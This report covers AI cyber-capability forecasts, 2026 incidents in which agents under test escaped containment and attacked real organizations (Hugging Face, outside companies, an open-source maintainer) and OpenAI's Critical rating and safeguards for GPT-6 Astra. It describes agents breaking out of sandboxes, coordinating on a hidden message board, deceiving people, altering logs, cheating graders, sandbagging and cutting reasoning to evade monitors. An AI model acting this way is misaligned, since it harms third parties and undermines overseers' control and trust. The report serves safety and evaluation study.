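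Lyptus's estimates also depend on the token budget. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. The difference is about 1.8 doublings, so the larger budget lengthened the horizon by as much as 10 months of progress would at the rate Lyptus estimated. Lyptus's researchers think their figures probably still understate the rate of progress.

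### A prediction with a date

AISI wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve "Zero Energy", its hardest cyber range. After Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", AISI had built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. Zero Energy, one of these, simulates the network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a route to the goal. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in five hours, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

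AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy: GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours, the figure used in headlines, but its median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's explanation that a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended, though no login credentials. They therefore solved an easier version of the range than the one AISI had designed. The error makes this a weaker test of the prediction, but the prediction was probably still wrong. If GPT-5.6 Sol started from the same position, its failure shows that the remaining work was still hard.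 As in AISI's other ranges, nobody was defending the network, and OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure. On AISI's February estimate, the time horizon of the best models more than doubles in five months. Designers who want a test to last a year after it is finished therefore have to plan for models about 17 months ahead, whose horizons would be roughly 12 times as long on that estimate. An error in the doubling time would change that multiple considerably.

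AISI underestimated progress with its November trend, its February trend and its prediction about "Zero Energy". These errors suggest a tendency to expect too little progress, but there are only three, and the first two involve the same pair of models. AISI now says there is no evidence that the acceleration will slow down. This is weaker than a forecast because it gives no rate or date, so nobody will be able to score it as they could the prediction about "Zero Energy".

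### Planning without a reliable date

Even with a perfect forecast of time horizons, developers couldn't tell when a model will reach a capability threshold, because they define thresholds by what a model could do to real systems, not by how long a task would take a person. AISI says its evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold or how well it would do against defended systems.

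Percentage test scores are no better for forecasting. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reported that its models' capture-the-flag score had risen from 27% with GPT-5 in August to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Peters notes that the score on CVE-Bench, a public test built from real flaws in web applications, rose from 40% to 80% over the same period. A straight line through the two capture-the-flag scores reaches 100% in January 2026. But a perfect score would show only that the test had become too easy, not whether the model could break into a well-defended company.

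OpenAI expected upcoming models to continue the same trend, so it began planning and evaluating as though each new one could reach "High", the second-highest level in its safety framework. It did not necessarily consider each model that capable, but a late or inconclusive test result no longer delays its preparations.

A more common approach is an early-warning level, a lower level of ability that tells the developer to start preparing. How low it has to be depends on the doubling time, on how often the developer tests, and on how long the safeguards take to build. Suppose a developer considered a time horizon of 16 hours dangerous, tested every three months and needed three months to prepare. In the worst case, a model passes the warning level just after a test, and the developer has to allow for six months of growth:

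warning level = 16 hours / 2^(6/d)

The warning level would be 9.5 hours with a doubling time of 8 months and 6.6 hours with a doubling time of 4.7 months. If Mythos Preview's horizon was two hours, the growth since Sonnet 4.5 amounts to a doubling roughly every two months, and at that rate the warning level would have to be two hours.

Testing every month instead of every three would raise that last figure to four hours, because the developer would find out sooner. But developers have to measure the interval between versions of a model, not only between releases, since AISI saw a large jump between two checkpoints of Mythos Preview. When growth is fast and preparation is slow, the warning level falls so low that almost every new model exceeds it. It then has the same effect as OpenAI's rule of treating each model as a possible High.

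If developers assume a model is more dangerous than it is, their safeguards can block people who are repairing software. OpenAI planned to reduce this problem with a trusted access programme that would give vetted defenders more of its models' abilities. Developers can easily adopt a broad assumption about danger early, but they still have to decide which requests to refuse. OpenAI was still deciding which abilities to restrict when it announced the programme.

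Organizations that defend networks face the same uncertainty with less information. In June 2026, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date within months, according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). Engadget reports that after the "Zero Energy" result, the NCSC advised organizations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated and to take old systems offline. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the advice was not new, only more urgent. Most of it is worth following whether the true doubling time is three months or eight.

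## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents under test

The tests behind these forecasts can cause harm. To learn what a model can do, testers give an agent an attack to carry out and switch off safeguards that would normally stop it, so they rely on isolating the agent from real targets. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents under test had acted against outsiders without permission. The largest case was a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

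### The test and the agents that took part

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model writes exploits. Each task gives the agent a program with a particular vulnerability, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing several models with reduced safeguards.

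OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to an internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and never planned to release it.

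Many of the tasks had no solution, because it is hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is exploitable. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. At OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one ((0.93/198) / (0.07/700)).

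On July 8, agents got out of the test environment and reached the internet. They were meant to work separately, but they also improvised a message board to communicate with one another. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, roughly 1,200 used the board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The break-in lasted from July 11 to July 13. According to OpenAI's technical account, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access in several groups of machines. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer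 content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a related test.

### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI describes the attack mainly as cheating, with agents searching for solutions to copy. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mostly trying to find out how ExploitGym graded them. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had also read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would check whether they had obtained the flag through the intended flaw. They hoped records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would show them how to get past this check.

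OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have submitted their flags days earlier, and breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their scores. OpenAI's account includes this too, so the two reports differ mainly in emphasis.

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The company still had to replace its credentials and rebuild the affected machines.

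Many agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One agent noted that it should not do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization and continued. Some agents left the message board after reading what was happening there, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began soon joined in. Wijk and colleagues attribute this to the agents' belief that the group's research would be useful and to their general inclination to help other agents.

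The agents also organized themselves to some extent. One sent about 10% of the work assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have, but can't say how much of the coordination was useful and how much was distracting. The group never found a general way to fool the grader it had imagined.

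### Who noticed, and how long attribution took

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, when the language models it uses to sort through security alerts flagged it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, said that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack from beginning to end. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know which model was behind it.

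Hugging Face needed its own AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Wijk and colleagues had the same problem when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the agents' records, until OpenAI gave them access without the cyber classifiers.

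OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, OpenAI's security monitoring detected suspicious activity in its research systems. Agents had been attacking those systems too and had by then gained administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had left behind. On July 20, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in, which connected the two investigations.

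Attribution took nine days from the start of the break-in. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI announced its role on July 21, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the break-in to OpenAI without its help, because the evidence Hugging Face held included the name of an OpenAI server.

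OpenAI's monitoring raised the decisive alert because the agents were attacking OpenAI. It had raised no such alert during the three days they spent attacking Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not stop that attack. Many of the runs ended on July 12 for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not determine, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents' access the next day.

### Warnings since May

Agents at OpenAI had been behaving similarly for weeks. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board and moving through the research network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

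On July 4, the agents' activity caused an internal service to fail. Investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, told its maker about the vulnerability and resumed its cyber tests on July 7. The agents were back on the internet within about a day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some of these warnings should have led to an earlier response, and says the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of the message board. By July 5, different people at OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet, communicate without permission and take over an internal system. Anyone who had known all of this would have been much less surprised by an attack on an outside company.

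Training had also encouraged such behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score, which made similar behaviour more likely. After the incident, OpenAI searched its training records and found that both this kind of probing and serious cases of unauthorized communication between agents had become more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model.

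OpenAI says the monitoring system it now uses, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI already knew the details of this incident when it refined its monitors, so the incident isn't an independent test of them. An alert alone also wouldn't have been enough, since staff received one in June and let the run continue.

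OpenAI found that agents can become over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they run with the instructions and software that its customers get. If 700 agents would otherwise attack, a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven. In July, one agent's discovery drew in hundreds of others, so whether agents can reach each other may matter more than how many are willing to start an attack.

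### How independent was the investigation?

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and wrote. OpenAI chose the period they would cover and agreed with them on seven questions, one of which it had requested. It could remove non-public information from their report, but they write that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They had no access to the research model and didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response.

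The three researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the transcripts because they were far too long for three people to read. The model made errors that the researchers didn't catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. They never caught it lying, but they aren't confident that they would have.

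The transcripts are not entirely reliable either. Many agents aimed to hide how they had obtained their flags, and some found ways to make the record of a command differ from what had happened. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. But Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of altered entries in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI gave them, about 7% of the total. These alterations were small and obvious trials. More skilful ones would have been harder to find, so the fact that they found none is only weak reassurance.

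METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would need to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples. Wijk and colleagues could interview staff but could not use the main model to test whether it would behave the same way again.

### Four break-ins in Anthropic's records

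OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. On July 23 it began reviewing 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how models broke into the systems of three organizations. Neither of the two organizations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

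All three incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, so Claude mistook the real systems it found for part of the exercise.

The three models reacted differently when evidence appeared that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and obtained several hundred rows of data from its database. In all four runs it eventually recognized that the system was real, but it carried on. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one, but stopped after it worked out that the target had no connection with the exercise.

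Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, published a malicious software package in a widely used public library for programmers. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then concluded that the environment was staged, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.

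The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those Anthropic reviewed. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports a case that this review did not find, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another outside system in January 2026. Anthropic found it by searching a much larger set of records, 481 million according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review, and Anthropic says it found no other cases as severe. That conclusion depends on Claude recognizing misconduct by other versions of itself.

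### Irregular's part in the incidents

Irregular built the evaluations in all four of Anthropic's cases. Meta and Google also had cases in tests that went through Irregular. The Next Web, which described the situation during the summer as "three breaches, three labs, one vendor", argues that Anthropic's cases are a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four separate model failures. On this view, one supplier's mistake can affect every developer that uses its tests.

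Irregular says its cases involved no sophisticated cyber action. Anthropic's account largely supports this, since its models exploited weak passwords and other basic mistakes rather than complex vulnerabilities. But these simple methods were enough to get into real companies, and two of the victims hadn't noticed. The lack of sophistication indicates that the models' abilities were not the surprising part, but it is much less reassuring about the harm that a test with an open network can do.

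There is also disagreement about how much the models are to blame. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend, since Claude had been told it had no internet access and its task was to attack. By the time of its wider review, Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5's recklessness, SecurityWeek reports. The two judgements are compatible, because the false description of the environment explains why Claude began attacking real systems but can't fully explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognizing that they were real.

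Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models was the one that stopped, but warned that three unplanned incidents are not a controlled comparison. AISI's experience with Mythos 5 in the same month is another reason for caution.

### AISI's 19 unsanctioned actions

In late July, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs. It had given the agents internet access, as it usually did in its cyber tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions in 10 of those runs that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organizations.

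Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 broke the limits in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). The other five models had no incidents in a combined 44 runs. These percentages are poor estimates of how often each model would do this elsewhere, because most of the actions belonged to one connected line of activity. Some agents also found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

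In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them into accepting the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases the outcome depended on people being alert, and that no technical barrier would have reliably stopped a more capable agent.

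On the morning of July 28, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. The team stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general network monitoring because the test itself had no live monitoring.

As at OpenAI, the agents were working on hard tasks, and a mistake in the instructions led agents in some runs to believe that no legitimate solution existed. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents in other runs broke the limits even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to leave outside systems alone, because it assumed that models with alignment training didn't need such instructions.

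AISI doesn't know to what extent the agents thought the scenario was fictional. On October 23, it published a follow-up examining why Mythos 5 tried to attack the open-source project.

### Different causes, and different surprises

The agents reached the outside world in different ways, so no single repair would have prevented every case.

| Tester | How the agents reached outsiders | What they did | Who noticed first |
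|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Exploited unknown flaws to get out | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, during the attack |
| Anthropic | Used a connection left open by mistake | Broke into four outside systems | Anthropic, in old records |
| AISI | Used internet access the testers had allowed | Tried to plant code and deceive people | AISI, within three days |

Checking the network before each test would have prevented Anthropic's incidents. It would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the agents had no direct internet access and got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws. AISI could have prevented its incident by restricting the access it had granted.

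In all these cases, the agents kept pursuing the task after their methods had stopped being legitimate. Anthropic thinks its models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the instructions had stated clearly which systems were in scope. This may be right for an agent that is mistaken about where it is, because clear instructions can correct that belief. They do less to restrain an agent that understands the limit and looks for a way past it. ExploitGym's instructions stated that agents could use only the intended flaw, but the agents made enormous efforts to get around that rule.

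The incidents were also surprising in different ways. OpenAI underestimated what its agents could do, especially together, and did not foresee that they would attack another company to improve a test score. Anthropic already knew its models had the abilities they used, but had misjudged the setting in which they used them. AISI also knew that its agents could attack networks, but did not expect them to deceive real people. It had accepted the risk of giving earlier models open internet access, and admits that it didn't reconsider this quickly enough as models improved.

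Earlier tests had given some warning. In March, AISI published a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of a sandbox. In April, it reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes had worked out AISI's name and the identity of a person running it. AISI published its report on cheating, which described agents attacking systems outside their task, on July 21, four days before its own incident began. Anthropic had evidence of its January and April incidents in its records, but didn't look for it until another company's agents had caused a public breach.

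### How testers have changed their methods

OpenAI stopped ExploitGym, locked away the research model's weights and paused some of its training. It now isolates risky test environments with two independent layers of network controls, so the failure of one control should no longer be enough to let an agent out. It also requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule addresses the wrong decision made in June, when the people on call saw the alert and had to judge for themselves whether the run was dangerous.

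OpenAI is also changing what it rewards in training. Its graders increasingly assess how an agent completed a task, and give credit for stopping safely or reporting that a task is broken. The researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) believe better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day its review first found possible internet access. It committed to monitor test transcripts continuously and check its suppliers' environments more rigorously. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, says the company was still analyzing its own incidents and the one at AISI, and planned to have METR review them independently.

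AISI now requires testers to justify internet access each time. It is adding detailed network controls to its cyber ranges, monitoring that can block an action during a test, and checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. An October 1 update described the changes AISI had made so far and the remaining work.

These restrictions make tests less realistic, and an agent that can't download a tool may look less capable than it is. Monitoring distorts tests less, because it doesn't interfere with an agent that stays within its limits. Testers can also replace the internet with a simulation and see whether agents attack it without permission, as AISI did with GPT-6 Astra in September. But Anthropic's incidents made a drawback of simulations clear: a model that has learned to assume that realistic targets are part of an exercise may treat a real company the same way.

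## OpenAI's Critical threshold and the release of Astra

While OpenAI was still tightening its test environments after the Hugging Face break-in, it found that its next model might be much better at hacking than any it had released. It launched that model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3, 2026. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at "Critical", the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. The framework, which OpenAI first published in December 2023, sets capability thresholds for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI that improves AI.

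### High and Critical

Under the framework's 2025 version, a model is "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It could do so by automating end-to-end attacks on "reasonably hardened" (fairly well protected) targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities useful in real operations.

OpenAI considers a model Critical if it meets either of two conditions, which the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats. The first is that the model, "without human intervention", can find and write working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of end-to-end attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

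OpenAI's High and Critical levels are close together. When OpenAI warned in December 2025 that coming models might reach High, it already mentioned working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI admits new models likely to pose 'high' cybersecurity risk*. Critical therefore differs from High mostly in how many systems the model can defeat, how well protected they are, and how much help the model needs.

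OpenAI gives no number for "many", so it could mean three browsers or thirty unrelated products. "Hardened" could describe any up-to-date program with its normal protections switched on, or only a system whose owner has added further defences and watches for intruders. "Without human intervention" presumably allows a person to choose the target, but it is less clear whether they may also supply the source code or point out a mistake halfway through. Because of these ambiguities, evaluators could agree on every test result and still place a model at different levels.

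### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity when it released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026. This was a precaution, in line with its plan to prepare for each new model as if it could reach High. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest public model before Astra, was also High.

On August 6, after a few days of new test results and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) said Astra had reached critical hacking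 abilities, which OpenAI had not yet claimed. OpenAI made the designation definite on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI acted when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, so the protections did not have to wait 25 days for a final answer. But OpenAI had to pause work on Astra that did not meet the new security requirements, so the model had reached a possible Critical level before the protections for that level were fully in place. The framework defines what a Critical model can do but does not include a forecast of when one will appear, so it cannot be used to tell whether Astra came earlier than OpenAI had expected.

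### What the tests found

Astra's most quoted result is its score of 100% on ExploitBench, a public test that OpenAI ran itself. ExploitBench consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the agent receives the source code, the patch and a description of the flaw, and must write an exploit. It earns partial credit for up to 16 intermediate achievements and full credit for running arbitrary code. OpenAI combined the results of five attempts per flaw.

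A perfect score on this test can't show that a model meets the zero-day condition, because the test tells the agent where the flaw is. OpenAI also suspected contamination. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw, and used it to take control.

OpenAI therefore built a set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra gained full control much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far less text. It also found two zero-days during the test and used them in its exploits. These results are much better evidence that Astra's skill doesn't depend on memorization, although all 20 flaws come from one program.

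OpenAI also reran ExploitGym, the test behind the July break-in. The updated version has 869 tasks and keeps the agents offline. It also includes a judge, which OpenAI's July version lacked, to check whether the agents used the intended flaw. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on the new version too.

The other comparisons include several by Irregular, the security company that had built the tests in Anthropic's incidents.

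| Test | Measured by | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench: analyzing programs without their source code, best of four attempts | OpenAI | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench: breaking software of the kind used to contain agents | OpenAI | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber: attacking real software and hardware | Irregular | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench: long attacks with several stages, average success | Irregular | 59% | 27% |
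| Atomic Challenges: evasion tasks, average success | Irregular | 52% | 51% |

The Sandbox Bench result is directly relevant to the summer's break-ins because OpenAI modelled the 22 targets on software in its own systems. All but one of the flaws in them were zero-days. OpenAI points out that its real environments have further layers behind this software. Still, Astra got through this layer about half the time, compared with one time in 22 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

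FrontierCyber has no planted flaws, so the agent often has to discover one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* breaks down the results by how difficult the designers expected each challenge to be. Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the seven Elite challenges. The three lower categories seem a poor guide to actual difficulty, since both models did better on Hard than on Medium.

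Astra found zero-days in a widely used database system, a browser and a modern phone. The browser exploit worked with the browser's sandbox switched off, so by itself it would not give an attacker control of a normal user's computer. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but did not see it successfully attack a fully hardened target. The evasion score is another reason for caution about how Astra would perform against well-defended networks, since it is apparently no better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection, despite being much better at getting in.

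The strongest evidence for the designation comes from OpenAI's own experts, who set Astra to work on a widely used browser and an operating system. They gave it a goal, the source code and common research tools, and let it use up to 64 helper agents. They supervised it for safety and checked its results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer its research.

In the browser test, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and produced a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system test, Astra needed less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes an attack that combined several flaws, while its system card says that one was enough.

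### Does Astra fit the definition?

On a generous reading, it does, because the browser and the operating system were both hardened in the ordinary sense, and with Irregular's finds and the Sandbox Bench targets included, the systems can reasonably be called "many". On a strict reading, the case is incomplete, because the experts tested only two products, and an outside company that tried a much wider range of targets had no success against the best-protected ones.

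OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened". They may also have put different amounts of effort into eliciting Astra's capabilities, since OpenAI let it work for more than a day with dozens of helpers. Either explanation would make the two sets of results compatible, but the results don't show how much protection is enough to stop Astra.

The browser test is also a borderline case of "without human intervention". Astra did all the technical work, but its first exploit attacked a weaker copy of the browser, and it took experts to notice. Someone without that expertise might have believed the exploit was finished.

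OpenAI has less evidence for the strategy condition. Astra completed nine of the ten scenarios in Irregular's CyScenarioBench at least once, but the benchmark tests long attacks, not necessarily new strategies. AISI's "Zero Energy" result in December came closer to showing a new strategy because the designers had not planted a route to the goal, though nobody was defending that network.

Given these doubts, OpenAI was probably right to classify Astra as Critical. If Astra is not quite Critical, the mistake causes some delay and some unnecessary refusals. The opposite mistake, classifying a Critical model as High, could have let OpenAI train and release it with protections designed for a less capable model.

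### Pauses and monitoring

A Critical model needs strong safeguards while it is still in development, as well as before its release. The summer's break-ins had shown why.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, gives both the designation and the Hugging Face incident as reasons for slowing down, so their effects are hard to separate. For two weeks, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, and was still holding back some smaller experiments on September 1.

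The requirements for Astra were stricter. OpenAI encrypted the saved versions of the model, limited who could use them, and required the model to pass behavioural tests before employees could use it as a coding agent. Before the summer, OpenAI had monitored the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest. From August 7, it monitored every use of Astra that involved tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, so a future developer in a hurry could save money by monitoring less.

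OpenAI extended a similar system to customers when it released Astra. Classifiers monitor Astra's reasoning and actions, and can pause or end a task that appears to exceed what the user asked for. The system runs alongside the agent instead of approving each step, so the agent can do harm before the system intervenes. The system also can't automatically pause certain requests from outside software, because it can't link them into one continuous task.

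Astra's written reasoning is also less dependable as evidence than that of earlier models. In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack a forbidden target and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra then wrote much less reasoning, and in some successful attacks none at all. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every attack.

Sandbagging, or failing a test on purpose, is harder to catch. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read only the model's reasoning detected less than 11% of cases. It detected nearly all cases with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI acknowledges that it probably could not reliably catch Astra secretly underperforming. This weakens any later claim, based on a failed test, that a model like Astra is below a threshold, but it doesn't weaken the finding that Astra is Critical,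 since a model can't fake a working exploit by holding back.

### An attacker who can retry

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably. One test used prompts that attacking models had written to get past the refusals of earlier GPT models. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber requests (95% confidence interval: 88.4% to 94.4%), while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. These prompts are much harder than normal traffic, and half came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in training.

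The remaining 8.5% matters because an attacker can keep trying. If each new prompt had an independent chance p of getting through, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 8.5%, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once, and 26 attempts would raise that to about 90%. With GPT-5.6 Sol, where p is 41%, five attempts would be enough to exceed 90%. Better refusals therefore mean that a determined attacker would need about five times as many attempts, but they don't prevent the attacker from eventually succeeding.

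Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker gains nothing by repeating a prompt that Astra reliably refuses, but can reuse or share one that works. Testers worry most about a universal jailbreak because attackers who have one don't need to find another.

The test also covers only the model, while the public product adds two classifiers. A fast one picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a slower one reads them and blocks dangerous answers. If these classifiers hypothetically stopped 95% of what Astra let through, each attempt would succeed 0.4% of the time, and an attacker would need over 500 attempts for a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI would have many opportunities to notice the account before then. It applies a stricter version of Astra's refusals to accounts that look risky, and can suspend them. But this calculation assumes that the classifiers and the model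 make unrelated mistakes, and a prompt that disguises an attack as routine maintenance might fool both.

An attacker usually needs more than one answer from a model. Because some jailbreaks also make a model less capable, OpenAI judges a jailbreak partly by whether the jailbroken model can still write good exploits. Four private companies that had more information about Astra's safeguards than a customer would have tried to break them, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. It expects that some universal jailbreaks will always exist and aims to make finding them take a lot of resources.

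### Two tests of staying in scope

Refusals protect against a malicious user, but not against a model that oversteps the limits of a legitimate task. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tested for this by taking the hardest ExploitGym problems and planting a second copy of the flag in a nearby service that was not part of the task. Breaking into the service was difficult but easier than solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the service in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs.

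AISI tested the same tendency and got nearly the opposite result. In its simulation, an agent works on a hard security challenge after earlier attempts have failed, and finds that it seems to have internet access. AISI then checks whether the agent carries out a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people will install. On September 28, AISI reported that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. Astra did it in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*.

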